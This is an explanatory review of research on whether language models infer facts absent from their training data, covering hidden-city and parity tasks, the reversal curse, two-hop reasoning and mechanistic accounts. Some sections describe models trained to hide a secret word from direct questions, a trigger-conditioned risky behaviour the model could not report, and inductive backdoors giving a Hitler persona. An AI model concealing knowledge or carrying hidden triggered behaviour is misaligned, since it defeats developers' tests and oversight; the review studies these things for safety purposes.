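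In all of these tasks, the model can attach the answer to a name, such as City 50337, but the Mixture of Functions task provides no name. Each document shows three inputs and their outputs under one of two rules, picked at random, and nothing in the data states that there are two rules. The models learned to predict the outputs almost perfectly. They did poorly, but better than the baseline, at picking exactly the right two rules from a list of five. They also did better than chance at identifying how many rules there were. This is weak evidence, but it comes from the task that most resembles a real collection of text, where clues to the same fact need not share a label.

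Parity Learning has eight variables, four equal to 1 and four equal to 0. Each document shows only whether a sum of four to six of them is odd or even. A statement such as "X1 + X2 + X3 is odd" doesn't determine any of the three values, so a solver has to find an assignment that fits many sums at once. After 32,000 examples, GPT-3.5 models gave the correct values an average probability of 80%, compared with 50% for guessing. The facts are somewhat less scattered here than in Locations, because a variable can occur more than once in a sum, and a pair of the same variable always adds an even number. If the three lengths are equally common, canceling these pairs reduces about 6% of the documents to a single variable and reveals its value.

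### Ruling out guesses

A model might answer "Paris" because Paris is famous, even if it learned nothing from the distances. To measure this, Treutlein and colleagues averaged the probability the model gave to "Paris" across questions about all the hidden cities, and used that average as the baseline. A model that says "Paris" every time would score no higher than the baseline. In Functions, a model that always gives one of the 19 definitions but ignores the name in the question would average 1/19, or about 5%, on both the test and the baseline.

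A model with no fine-tuning is the more obvious comparison, but it often refuses to say what City 50337 is, which makes its score artificially low. Treutlein and colleagues used it mainly on multiple-choice questions.

They also put up to 200 clues into the prompt of GPT-3.5 without fine-tuning it, and asked the same questions. This worked worse than fine-tuning in all five tasks and essentially failed in Locations, Coins and Parity Learning. The prompt held far fewer clues than the fine-tuning data, but going from 10 clues to 200 made little or no difference, so the number of clues was probably not the main problem. A likelier reason is that the model had to do the whole inference in one forward pass. Fine-tuning spreads the work over hundreds or thousands of updates, each moving the weights a little closer to values that fit the data.

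Treutlein and colleagues also conclude that GPT-3.5 probably learned the city's identity during fine-tuning. If it cannot infer the city from 200 distances in its prompt, it is unlikely to do so by silently recalling memorized distances when asked.

The researchers chose tasks to demonstrate out-of-context reasoning and did not try to optimize the prompts, so the comparison doesn't show that training generally beats prompting. The ban on chains of thought also matters, because a model allowed to write out its steps can treat 200 distances as an ordinary geometry problem.

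### Larger models and real datasets

Treutlein and colleagues trained both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on four tasks, leaving out Functions because of the cost, and GPT-4 scored higher on all four. In Locations, GPT-4 also learned the distances better, with an average error of about 180 km. In the other three tasks, both models predicted held-out training examples about equally well, so GPT-4's advantage was in stating or using the hidden value.

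This suggests that larger models make such inferences more reliably, but the evidence is thin. OpenAI had not disclosed how the two models differ or how its fine-tuning service works. When Treutlein and colleagues repeated Parity Learning on two sizes of Llama 3, an open model from Meta, both beat the baseline, but the 8-billion-parameter model was better at stating the values than the 70-billion-parameter one. All of these models are several generations old, so their scores probably understate what current models can do.

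Treutlein and colleagues doubted that the models of 2024 could infer dangerous facts in this way, since that would take much more complex reasoning. Their results varied widely between runs and with the wording of the question. They had also built each dataset to teach one narrow structure. In pretraining data, the clues are scattered among a vast amount of irrelevant text, which could make the inference harder, though they thought the variety of the data might also help. However, they said in the online discussion that basically every task they tried worked once they had adjusted its difficulty.

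Some readers of that discussion thought "reasoning" overstated the results. GPT-3.5 can already represent the function x − 176, write it in Python and apply it. One commenter suggested that each training example slightly strengthens the connection between the name f and this existing concept, until the name alone activates it. The rest of the model would then behave as if the prompt contained "x − 176". One author agreed that this might explain the results, but replied that models learn to predict the training examples much more reliably than they learn to state the hidden value, so a model that can predict the examples can't necessarily state the value.

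If the commenter is right, the size of the missing piece matters. In Locations, the model already had a detailed concept of Paris and only needed to connect a code to it. Similarly, if a secret process uses a known compound as its catalyst, the model only needs to connect the process to that compound. A method with ten unfamiliar steps is harder because the model has no existing concept of the whole method to connect a name to. Another commenter thought models could use new connections to make further ones, gradually extending what they can infer. The five tasks do not test this, and the poor results on combining functions give it little support.

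### A secret word

Later experiments used models whose weights anyone can download instead of OpenAI's service. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) repeated Locations and Functions on Google's Gemma 3 12B, mainly to find out what changes inside the model. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025), Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues hid a single word instead of a city or a function.

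Researchers fine-tuned 20 copies of Gemma 2 9B, each on conversations in which an assistant gives hints about one common English noun, such as "smile", and the user never guesses it. A stronger model that knew the word wrote the conversations, and automatic checks confirmed that the word never appeared in them. To give fitting hints, a copy would presumably have to infer the word.

The copies never gave the secret word when asked for it directly. Cywiński and colleagues then had them play three rounds and began the copies' next reply with a phrase such as "My secret word is". The copies completed the phrase correctly in 57.5% of attempts, compared with 2% without the three rounds.

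The difference makes the result hard to interpret. After three rounds, the prompt contains the model's own hints, and the model may be guessing the word from them. A separate model that saw only the hints guessed the word in 54.5% of attempts, nearly as often. The hints may also be partly memorized from training. Better evidence that the copies had inferred the word is that it can often be detected in their internal activity while they write hints that avoid it.

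The experiment does show that a model's failure to state a fact is weak evidence that it hasn't learned the fact. These copies had learned not to reveal the word, so a developer who only asked for it would have concluded, perhaps wrongly, that they hadn't learned it.

### Behaviours that the data never name

The hidden fact can also be about the model's own behaviour. In *Tell Me About Yourself* (January 2025), Betley, Bao and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples of a behaviour and then asked the models to describe themselves. In one experiment, a model learned to take the risky option in financial choices. According to Evans, the training data did not mention risk, but the model afterwards described itself as "risk-loving". Models that had learned to write insecure code said that their code was insecure.

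Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, repeated three of these experiments on open models with 9 to 32 billion parameters. In the third, the model plays a game in which it must get the user to say a target word without saying it first. The table shows how often the models correctly described the learned behaviour after training with full-size fine-tuning add-ons and with a minimal add-on that changed a single layer.

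| Learned behaviour | Full-size add-on | Minimal add-on |
|---|---|---|
| Taking risks | 100% | 100% |
| Writing insecure code | 82% | 85% |
| Steering the user towards "ring" | 72% | 66% |
| Steering the user towards "spring" | 68% | 56% |

Some of the questions were easy. "Which do you prefer: risk or safety?" has only two possible answers, and one question about the game mentions the target word itself. Bozoukov and colleagues also give no scores for models without fine-tuning. Another of their tests provides a partial check. They transferred the internal change learned from risky choices to a model tested on insecure code, and vice versa. Only 10% to 22% of the answers then matched the behaviour in question, so the high scores are not just a side effect of fine-tuning in general.

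A model can also learn a rule well and fail to report it. Agarwal (2026), in *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?*, fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to write recipes without garlic, butter, heavy cream, soy sauce or sugar. No training prompt mentioned a ban. One version learned to imitate recipes in which a program had replaced these ingredients, and the other received a reward for leaving them out. Both versions avoided all five ingredients in about 90% of new dishes, up from 4%.

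Agarwal then asked the models which ingredients a traditional chef would use but they would avoid. On average, they named 0.16 of the five banned ingredients after imitation and 0.07 after reward training. The original model, which had no ban, named 0.48. Adding 20 examples of correct self-description to the training data did not help.

The models probably failed because training had made them less willing to output these words at all. When asked what a professional chef would put in the dish, the original model mentioned at least one of the five ingredients 93% of the time, while the fine-tuned versions did so only 36% and 14% of the time. A correct answer about the ban has to contain the suppressed words, whereas a model that takes risks can still use the word "risk". The models may therefore have picked up the pattern despite these failures.

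Agarwal also reports that a model predicted its own choice of ingredients with 87.8% accuracy. But in that measurement the model left out garlic only 19% of the time, which is hard to reconcile with a model that avoids all five ingredients in about 90% of dishes.

### Identities that the data never name

In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (December 2025), Betley, Cocola and colleagues extended the method from single behaviours to whole identities. They fine-tuned a model on 90 details that fit the life of Adolf Hitler, such as a liking for Wagner's music. No single detail names him or is enough to identify him, but the model began to answer as Hitler. They also trained a model to use outdated bird names, and it then behaved as if it were living in the 19th century, even in answers unrelated to birds.

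As in the catalyst example, the clues together narrow the possibilities more than any one of them does. Millions of people have liked Wagner, but hardly anyone other than Hitler fits all 90 details.

Such inferences also fail when the clues seem to suggest a clear conclusion. In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, Terry (2026) fine-tuned two copies of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 100 examples each. One learned to name teams from the American South as its favourites, and the other to name teams from coastal states. Terry expected the first to become more conservative and the second more liberal, and chose nine political questions in advance to test this.

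Both copies' answers shifted away from the original model's in similar ways. Both became more supportive of abortion and of the right to bear arms. When Terry asked them to explain their more extreme ratings, many of the explanations were contradictory or meaningless. One began "Shafts of anxiety drive taco ingredient selection". Terry suggests that the copies may have learned only to express opinions, which the original model tends to avoid, or may have become less coherent and started giving scattered answers.

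The prediction depended on two steps, inferring a region from teams and then political views from the region. All nine questions were about politics, so the study can't show whether the copies had inferred the region. The second step is also weak, because many Southern football fans are liberal. Even an ideal reader who knew only someone's favourite team would learn only a little about that person's views on abortion. The result is therefore weaker evidence about whether a model can infer facts that its data do determine.

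*Generalization or Hallucination?* traces both correct and false inferences in five language models to the same tendency to associate concepts that occur together in training. Whether an inference is true depends on whether the concepts are causally related. A fine-tuned model may therefore confidently state an "inferred" fact that the clues don't support.

### Recognizing something from its description

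The experiments so far train a model on instances and ask for the rule or identity behind them. Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025), in *Out-of-Context Abduction*, tested whether a model can infer a name from instances when it knows the name only from a description. Abduction means inferring the explanation that best fits an observation, such as inferring that it rained because the lawn is wet.

Imran and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on descriptions of three fictitious chatbots. Pangolin always replies in German, Albatross answers only "yes" or "no" and is always wrong, and Axolotl uses words that begin with vowels. The training data contained no examples of the chatbots' replies. The researchers then gave the models a conversation history in which the assistant had behaved like one of the chatbots, and asked for the assistant's name.

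After at least one German reply, GPT-4o answered "Pangolin" in at least 84% of cases, up from 49% with no history. The method failed for the other two chatbots, and seeing text full of words that began with vowels made GPT-4o less likely to answer "Axolotl". GPT-4o mini failed with all three. The names Albatross and Axolotl take more tokens to write, which might explain some of the difference, but GPT-4o also described Pangolin's behaviour correctly more often than the others'. German is easier to notice than a preference for initial vowels.

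In this test, the examples of behaviour were in the prompt, so only half of the premises came from training. A second experiment put both halves into the training data. Imran and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o in seven rounds on replies in which a growing share of words began with a vowel. A copy that had first learned the chatbot descriptions reached an average of 50% vowel-initial words after four rounds, while a control model without them needed all seven. From the third round on, the copy called itself Axolotl more often than it used either of the other names. But it used the name less as training went on, and by the sixth round it did so less often than before the first round. It may have been forgetting the descriptions as it learned new material.

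This suggests another way a model could recover a fact that its developer excluded. One set of documents might describe a secret project under a code name, and another might record its purchases and experiments without the name. Even if the developer removes every document that links the two, a model could recognize from the description that the records belong to the project. GPT-4o succeeded in only one of three cases with very simple chatbots, which suggests that models of its generation would do this unreliably.

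### Whether a persona is a recovered fact

The Hitler experiment fits the formal set-up of *Connecting the Dots*. The hidden value z is the person whose life supplied the answers, each answer is a clue, and a model that identifies itself as that person has output z. Suppose a developer removes from a dataset every document that names an anonymous writer, but leaves in the writer's posts, which mention a home town, a former employer and a few favourite books. If a model trained on the posts writes a new one and signs it with the writer's real name, it has revealed the excluded fact, even though it was only imitating the writer.

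Much of what a model says in a persona was already in its pretraining data, though. When a model speaks as Hitler and gives opinions that were not among the 90 details, it draws on the many pretraining documents that stated those opinions outright. It inferred only the connection to Hitler from fine-tuning. Similarly, the model already knew what people eat in Paris, and inferred only that City 50337 was Paris. A model that adopts a persona therefore recovers an excluded fact only if the developer meant to exclude the connection it inferred.

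If a model only changes how it responds, that is weaker evidence that it inferred the hidden fact than if it names the fact. The model trained on old bird names may have inferred that its training text dates from the 19th century, or it may have become more likely to produce old-fashioned text in general. Inference is more plausible if the model can also give the text's approximate date when asked.

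The risk and code experiments are less direct evidence about excluded facts than Locations is, because they ask the model to describe itself. The training that supplied the clues for "I take risks" also made the model take risks, so it might answer correctly by detecting its own tendencies. That would not help it work out a fact about the outside world, such as the identity of City 50337, which is Paris however the model behaves. A model that says it is Hitler is wrong about itself, but its answer can still reveal the true fact that the training answers came from his life. To test for that fact alone, researchers could ask the fine-tuned model whose biography its training answers describe, with none of the 90 details in the prompt.

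## Combining facts learned from separate documents

Two documents can together imply a missing fact. One links A to B, the other links B to C, and the developer has removed every document that links A to C. In Evans's question about the Nobel Prize, A is Taylor Swift, B is her birth year, 1989, and C is that year's winner, Camilo José Cela. A reader with both documents can be certain of the answer, so P(F | D) is 1, and the only uncertainty is whether the model makes the inference.

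In the tasks with hidden cities and coins, a model that moved closer to the hidden value also got better at predicting its training documents. Here, though, a model can predict both documents perfectly without connecting A with C.

### Reading a fact backwards

*The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found that language models often failed to infer "B is A" from "A is B", an even simpler inference that needs only one document. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne", each worded 30 ways with the name and description in the same order. The largest version was right 96.7% of the time when the question gave the description and asked for the name, but 0.1% of the time when the question gave the name and asked for the description.

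For a second set of facts, the training sentences put the name first. Given only the description, the models assigned the correct name no more probability than a random one. Larger models, more data and examples of other facts in both orders did not help. But GPT-4 easily reverses such a sentence when it is in the prompt.

GPT-4 showed a similar gap on real people. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when Berglund and colleagues gave it those parents and asked for the famous child, it answered correctly only 33% of the time. They treat this result as tentative because they did not know what GPT-4's training data contained.

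The order of the names in a sentence can therefore determine which deductions a model makes. In the family example, "Wyatt Ross's sister is Nora Ross" and "Nora Ross's mother is Camila Flores" together imply the removed fact. The question "Who is Wyatt's mother?" follows both sentences in the order they were written. "Who is Camila's child?" asks for the same fact but requires the model to use both sentences in reverse. A developer who tried only the second question might wrongly conclude that the model could not recover the fact.

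Researchers have since found several remedies. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on both the original texts and reversed copies that kept names and other chosen phrases intact. The models then did much better on reversed questions. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) added sentences such as "The name of Alice is Alice" to the fine-tuning data. A model with a billion parameters then answered 50% of reversed questions correctly, up from almost none.

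The sentences added in the second remedy are true by definition, so they give an ideal reader no information and leave P(F | D) unchanged. There would be no reason for an exclusion test to flag them. Yet with these sentences added, the model went from almost never stating the reversed fact to stating it half the time.

These models may not be deducing anything. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) compared training methods that reduce the reversal curse, and its evidence suggests that the models store the two directions of a fact as separate entries. Whether the model deduced the reversed fact or stored it separately makes little difference to a developer if the model can state it.

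### Two invented facts

In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) tested the two-document case directly. They invented 693 trios, each made up of two people and a city. In one trio, Russ is married to Hay, who was born in a city called Showing, and the two-hop question is "In which city was Russ's spouse born?"

For 450 trios, the training data included both single facts and the two-hop question with its answer, sometimes with the intermediate step written out, which gave the models a chance to learn to combine facts. For the other 243, the data included only the single facts, in separate documents and in 30 wordings each. The birthplace of the first person's spouse is therefore an excluded fact for these 243 trios, because it follows from the two single facts but no document states it.

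Balesni and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o on this data. All four learned the individual facts. They answered the held-out two-hop questions with high accuracy when they could write a chain of thought, but did no better than chance when they had to answer immediately. In that case, Llama and Qwen assigned the correct city no higher probability than an answer taken from another test question.

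The same trained model can fail completely or mostly succeed, depending on whether it is allowed to first write a sentence like "The person Russ is married to, Hay, was born in Showing". Training examples with written steps also helped. When Balesni and colleagues left them out, Llama's chain-of-thought answers were much less accurate.

Balesni and colleagues next put both facts about a trio into the same training document. Llama then answered some of the held-out questions immediately. Adding a few details between the two facts, such as the couple's heights and love of climbing, lowered accuracy only a little. Adding facts about other couples lowered it more, and with ten other couples in between, accuracy fell back to chance. They suggest that when "Russ" and "Showing" occur in one document, training can link them directly. If so, the model didn't need to combine the two facts.

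Llama also had some success without fine-tuning when both facts were in the prompt, mixed in with facts about ten other trios.

### One invented fact and one natural one

In their last experiment, Balesni and colleagues made up only the first fact. A training document might state that Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala. Llama had already learned in pretraining that Martin Odersky created Scala, so it could in principle work out who created Nadia's favourite language. They used 17 small datasets of this kind, each with about 20 invented people.

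Llama recalled the invented facts over 99% of the time and the natural ones about 65% of the time. Without a chain of thought, it answered roughly 20% of the two-hop questions correctly. If it succeeded only when it knew both facts, it correctly answered about three in ten of the questions it had the knowledge to answer. Balesni and colleagues originally titled the paper *The Two-Hop Curse*, but this result made their conclusion less negative.

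The researchers could not explain why one natural fact made such a difference. Changes to the learning rate, the number of passes over the data and the use of paraphrases did not account for it.

Experiments on small models suggest a possible reason. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, trained an eight-layer model from scratch on made-up facts about abstract symbols. The training data stated every fact on its own, but combined only some of them in two-hop examples. The model learned to answer new two-hop questions if the second fact had appeared in some two-hop example. If the second fact had appeared only on its own, the model's accuracy stayed near chance, however well it knew both facts.

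Pretraining text probably uses the fact that Odersky created Scala in many indirect ways, whereas the invented data never used Hay's birthplace as the second step of an inference. If this is the reason, models should find it easier to use a new fact as the first step than as the second. Pairing a natural first fact with an invented second one would help test this, but Balesni and colleagues did not try that combination.

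The small-model failure also depends on the network's design. Zhang and colleagues found that a looped transformer, which passed the input through the same layers twice, succeeded on all the types of two-hop question they tested.

Looping isn't always enough. *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) tested models on two-hop questions whose middle term never appeared in a two-hop training example. An ordinary looped transformer answered almost none of them, while some of the paper's own looped designs answered nearly all of them when trained to predict only the answers. When training covered every token, as it does for a normal language model, accuracy rose and then fell, even though the model still recalled both facts. A developer who tested for an excluded fact at only one point in training could therefore get a misleading result.

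### Longer chains of invented facts

A chain can have more than two links. If a < b, b < c and c < d, then a < d. *Out-of-Context Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Shaki, La Malfa and colleagues, 2025) tested such inferences for order, equality and inclusion (one set being part of another). The researchers added new symbols to the vocabularies of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, then trained only the internal representations of those symbols. The models learned from yes-or-no questions about some pairs of symbols and had to answer questions about other pairs, with none of the training statements in the prompt.

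An earlier version of the paper, *Understanding the Logical Capabilities of Large Language Models via Out-of-Context Representation Learning* (2025), gives an example of a misleadingly high score. After training only on true statements about neighbouring symbols, Llama correctly accepted 97% to 99% of the longer comparisons, but it had mostly learned to say yes. When the question reversed two neighbours, making the statement false, it was right only 1% of the time.

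Shaki and colleagues then added false statements to balance the training data. Llama scored 61% on comparisons between symbols two places apart and 90% on those nine places apart. It seems to have arranged the symbols along something like a number line, where distant points are easier to tell apart. If it had worked through the chain link by link, it should have done worse on the longer comparisons.

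However, this is weaker evidence of chaining because the added statements include one that d is not smaller than a. In a strict order of different items, that alone implies a < d. Equality doesn't allow items to be arranged along a line in this way, and on equality Llama's accuracy fell from 57% at two steps to 45% at four, compared with 50% for guessing. On inclusion, it scored between 63% and 68%.

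The models mostly did better than chance but did not answer every query correctly. Shaki and colleagues point out that someone could still extract the correct answer by asking the question in several wordings. Their analysis also suggests that the core of the inference happened during training.

They argue that the reversal curse comes from the ambiguity of the word "is". Their evidence is that Llama learned that a = b implies b = a, with 75% accuracy after the simplest training. But they tested this with yes-or-no questions, which contain both symbols, whereas Berglund and colleagues' models had to produce a missing name. Ma and colleagues also found that models almost never succeeded in reversing sentences such as "Alice's husband is Bob", in which "is" plainly means identity.

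### Which experiment resembles an excluded fact

Which case is the closest match depends on where the model learned the two facts. Suppose a company fine-tunes a general model on its own records, and the certificate covers only the fine-tuning run. The model might learn from the records that a project uses the same alloy as a certain commercial turbine, and it might have learned what that alloy is from public text in its pretraining data. This resembles the case of Nadia and Scala, where an old, small model could sometimes answer immediately.

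If both facts appear only in the company's records, the experiment with two invented facts in separate documents is the closer match. The experiment that put both facts in the same document is the poorest match, because a careful exclusion test would probably flag such a document.

If the proof covers a model's whole pretraining, both facts may be ordinary and appear many times in many forms. None of the experiments with invented facts tests this case, so the best evidence comes from questions about the real world.

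All of these two-hop questions mention the intermediate step, which makes them easier in that respect than a question about a secret would be. In "In which city was Russ's spouse born?", the wording shows that the first step is to identify the spouse. A question such as "What is the project's key material?" doesn't mention the turbine, so the model also has to work out which two facts to combine. The high accuracy with a chain of thought may therefore overstate how easily someone could recover an excluded fact without already knowing roughly how it follows from other facts.

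### Two natural facts, answered immediately

How well a model combines two natural facts depends heavily on the term that connects them. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (2025) reports that the best models it tested combined the facts 80% of the time when that term was a country, but only 5% of the time when it was a year. The connecting term in Evans's question is a year, so it is the kind of question on which those models did very poorly.

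Later models do better on questions where an intermediate answer is a number. For example, to name the element whose atomic number equals the age at which Nikola Tesla died, a model has to recall that Tesla died at 86 and that element 86 is radon. Three-hop questions require one more fact. The table gives scores on a set of these questions, which the models had to answer without a chain of thought. Always giving the most common answer would score under 5%.

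| Model | Two-hop questions | Three-hop questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

Newer models did not always score higher, and Claude Opus 4.5 scored below Opus 4. Every model scored at or near chance on four-hop questions. Gemini's scores are slightly less certain than the others because its reasoning cannot be turned off. All replies with visible reasoning were marked wrong, but some hidden reasoning may have gone unnoticed.

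These scores for Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro come from prompts that ended with a count from 1 to 300. The numbers carry no information about the question, but they let the model do more computation before answering. Without the count, Gemini's scores dropped to 46% and 18%, and Opus 4's to 17% and 5%. Testing with only the bare question can therefore underestimate a model's ability to combine facts.

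Models combine facts more accurately when neither lookup depends on the other. Opus 4.5 was right 86% of the time and Gemini 3 Pro 89% when adding two recalled numbers, such as the atomic number of uranium and the mathematician Leonhard Euler's age at death. On questions that also required naming the element whose atomic number was the sum, these scores fell to 7% and 36%.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in 2026, can follow longer chains than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In one question, the model has to recall which inventor Belgrade's airport is named after, count the letters in that person's surname, and name the element with that atomic number. Other versions don't name Belgrade, so the model must first identify it as the national capital farthest downstream on the Danube. Both models had to answer with a single word, and OpenAI's system reported no reasoning tokens.

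| Where the question starts | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| The Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The longest river through Einstein's birth city | 20% | 0% |

These results come from 20 to 50 attempts at each of four hand-written questions that were chosen because they were instructive, so they don't give a general success rate. But they are strong evidence that models can combine separately learned facts without writing them down. Looping helped Zhang and colleagues' small model a lot, so part of Astra's lead may come from being a looped transformer.

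The skill seems to require a great deal of training. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) describes models with 8 billion parameters, pretrained on a trillion tokens, that could barely answer a two-hop question even with the facts in the prompt. The prompt gave three people's birth years and said that each of three other people was born in the same year as one of them. The best models picked the right year about 50% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing, and most of this advantage disappeared when the prompt included 500 tokens of unrelated text.

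### Whether the model remembered the answer

A model that answers Evans's question may have been trained on text containing the answer. A page about 1989 could mention both Swift's birth and Cela's prize. Even if the page didn't state the connection, training on it could link the two names directly, as in the same-document experiment. Nobody can check a whole pretraining collection for such pages.

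Invented facts avoid the problem, as do the new symbols in Shaki and colleagues' tests. A model can still guess, so Balesni and colleagues compared the correct answers with answers shuffled among the test questions. But facts learned in a short fine-tuning run may behave differently from facts that appeared thousands of times in pretraining, so Balesni and colleagues warn that such experiments can produce false failures.

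When a test uses natural facts, researchers have to make it unlikely that the model has memorized the answer. The Tesla question joins two facts that people would rarely mention together, and the questions for Astra were newly written. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* applies a stricter filter, dropping every question whose first and last terms might have appeared together in training.

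Balesni and colleagues also tested 19 commercial and open models on real-world questions, counting only questions for which a model knew both of the separate facts. To remove lucky guesses, they dropped questions that a model could answer even when part of the question was missing. This filter doesn't remove memorized answers to the full question, so they did not treat correct answers as proof of reasoning. Without a chain of thought, many of the models scored zero in most categories of question. Memorization could only have raised these scores, so those models often failed to combine facts they knew.

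A developer with a complete record of the training data could apply the strict filter exactly. The filter would have to reject any document that mentions both A and C, even if it does not state how they are connected. The model then could not be reproducing what it memorized from a single document that named both.

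## How the inference happens inside the model

A model could infer an excluded fact during training, as Treutlein and colleagues think happened with the hidden cities, or later, by combining premises when it answers a question. An inspector might find a conclusion inferred during training by examining the weights, without knowing what to ask. If the model combines the premises only when it answers, the weights hold only facts that the developer deliberately kept. The conclusion then exists only briefly, while the model processes a particular prompt, so the inspector has to find a question that triggers it.

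Nearly all language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a list of typically thousands of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention copies information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward block then processes each token's vector separately. Both add their results to the token's vector, which is the model's internal state at that point in the text. The model predicts the next token from the last token's final vector.

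### Fine-tuning as one added direction

*Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* reports that fine-tuning on tasks like the hidden city often amounts to adding one fixed vector to the model's internal state. The researchers fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B with a small add-on in a single layer. The add-on could contribute a different vector at every token, but when they recorded its output at 20 tokens of a training example and 20 tokens of an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar, almost all of the vectors lay along the same line.

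They then added only that direction to the original model, without the add-on. In the functions task, this reproduced part of the add-on's effect, though less reliably. They also trained a single vector from scratch with the rest of the model frozen. For cities and functions, they added it only at the code name, and for risky choices only at the last token before the answer. On questions about the hidden fact, the vector did at least as well as the add-on in all three tasks.

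Write h for the internal state at the code name "City 50337" and v for the added vector. The loss L(h + v) is large when the model predicts the distance in a training document badly. Each update moves v a small step, of size η, in the direction that reduces the loss fastest:

v ← v − η ∇L(h + v).

Training on each document pushes the vector toward making the model treat the code name as a place at the stated distance. A vector that makes the model treat the code name as Paris fits all the documents. The model already learned in pretraining how far Paris is from other places, so the vector doesn't need to contain any geography. The same vector also changes the answers about country and food, since the model computes those from the same internal state.

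On this account, the model infers the city during training, but someone inspecting the model may not recognize the result. In the experiments, the trained vectors usually bore little resemblance to the obvious candidate, which is the internal state for the real thing minus the state for the code name. Repeated training runs on the same function also gave quite different vectors. The words that an add-on's direction favoured most included "lowering" and "cautious" for a model trained to make safe choices, but for Tokyo they were fragments such as "teger" and "URI". So far, asking the model about the city is a better test than reading the vector.

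The explanation has gaps. For Tokyo, the method worked only in a few middle layers. Using add-ons in every layer barely worked for cities or functions, perhaps because they overfitted the training examples. In a fourth task, a model learned to take risks only when the prompt contained a trigger. One fixed vector reproduced even this conditional behavior, possibly by changing what the model attended to. But with either the vector or the add-on, the model could not report that it had a trigger, so the task doesn't show whether a single direction can explain every such inference.

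### The concept has to exist already

The paper's hypothesis is that fine-tuning links a new name to a concept the model already has, which resembles the commenter's explanation of the Functions results. Removing the sentences that identify City 50337 as Paris leaves the model's concept of Paris intact. If a developer removed all text about Paris, the distances would still determine a location, but the model would have no city to connect it to. Excluding a whole subject should therefore prevent the inference better than excluding single statements about it, and not only because it removes more clues. The researchers did not test this by removing a concept.

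Knowing the relevant facts is not enough either. In *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, Mehri and Schütze (2026) took relations that models already knew, such as which continent a place is in, and gave each answer a random animal, such as "crab" for Europe and "zebra" for Asia. They fine-tuned models on the animals for some places, without revealing the rule, and then asked for the animals for other places. A model that has learned "crab" for Paris can work out "crab" for Munich only by using its knowledge that both cities are in Europe.

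Before fine-tuning, researchers measured how well a linear probe could read the continent from the model's internal state. A linear probe is a simple classifier that uses only weighted sums of the numbers in that state. Across 70 relations, the probe's accuracy predicted how well the fine-tuned model handled new cases, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.92 across 11 models. The model's ability to state the original facts was a weaker predictor, with correlations between 0.63 and 0.74. So a model may recite two facts equally well but be able to build on only one of them.

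This could give a developer some warning, because the measurement needs only the model before fine-tuning. But it ranks whole relations and doesn't show whether the model will infer a particular fact.

### How the same process produces false inferences

*Generalization or Hallucination?* fine-tuned five models on facts about invented people, such as the city each lived in. For one person in five, the data also stated a second fact, paired with the first. In one version, the second fact was the local language, such as French for people in Paris. Other versions used arbitrary pairings, such as a country with a programming language. The researchers then asked the models for the second fact about everyone else.

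They ranked the expected answer among ten candidates, with 0 as the best rank. For real pairs of cities and languages, the average rank was between 0.00 and 0.13. For arbitrary pairings, it ranged from 0.15 to 4.55. Ranking the five candidates of the right kind first, in random order, would give an average of 2, and 17 of the 20 results for arbitrary pairings were better than that. The models had learned each made-up rule from a handful of examples, though less well than the real ones.

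To explain this, the paper analyses a transformer with one layer, one attention head and no feed-forward block. If the attention is held fixed, everything the model knows is in a table W, and its score for answer a to a question about person s and relation r is

W(a, s) + W(a, r).

A real transformer does not store this table directly. It has a value matrix, which selects what attention copies from a token, and an output matrix, which determines what the copy adds to the internal state. The table is the product of the two. Theorists often merge them into one matrix, since the merged model can represent exactly the same tables. But training fills the two versions in differently, as a simplified table for two people shows:

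| | Alice | Raul |
|---|---|---|
| Lives in Paris | 1 | 1 |
| Speaks French | 1 | x |

The training documents fix three of the table's entries, and the fourth, x, is the missing fact. With a merged matrix, gradient descent tends towards the table that fits the documents with the smallest sum of squared entries. That sum is 3 + x², so x ends up at 0 and the model learns nothing about Raul's language. With separate matrices, gradient descent tends towards the table with the smallest nuclear norm, a measure that tends to be lower when columns resemble one another. For x between 0 and 1, the nuclear norm is √(5 − 2x + x²), which is smallest at x = 1. Raul's column then matches Alice's, so the model infers that Raul speaks French.

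Nothing in this calculation depends on what the rows mean. If the second row is "Codes in Java", x still ends up at 1.

In a test with 80 people in 20 cities, where the training data included the language of only one person per city, both versions learned the training data perfectly, but only the version with separate matrices gave the right language for the others. If the data include the language of m people per city and omit it for n others, the paper proves that this version scores the correct missing answer above every wrong one by at least √(m/n) or 1, whichever is smaller. The guarantee holds even when m is 1, so deleting most examples of a rule may not stop a model from learning it. The proof covers only a very simple model whose attention does not change, but real transformers also keep the two matrices separate.

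### How a new fact reaches its consequences

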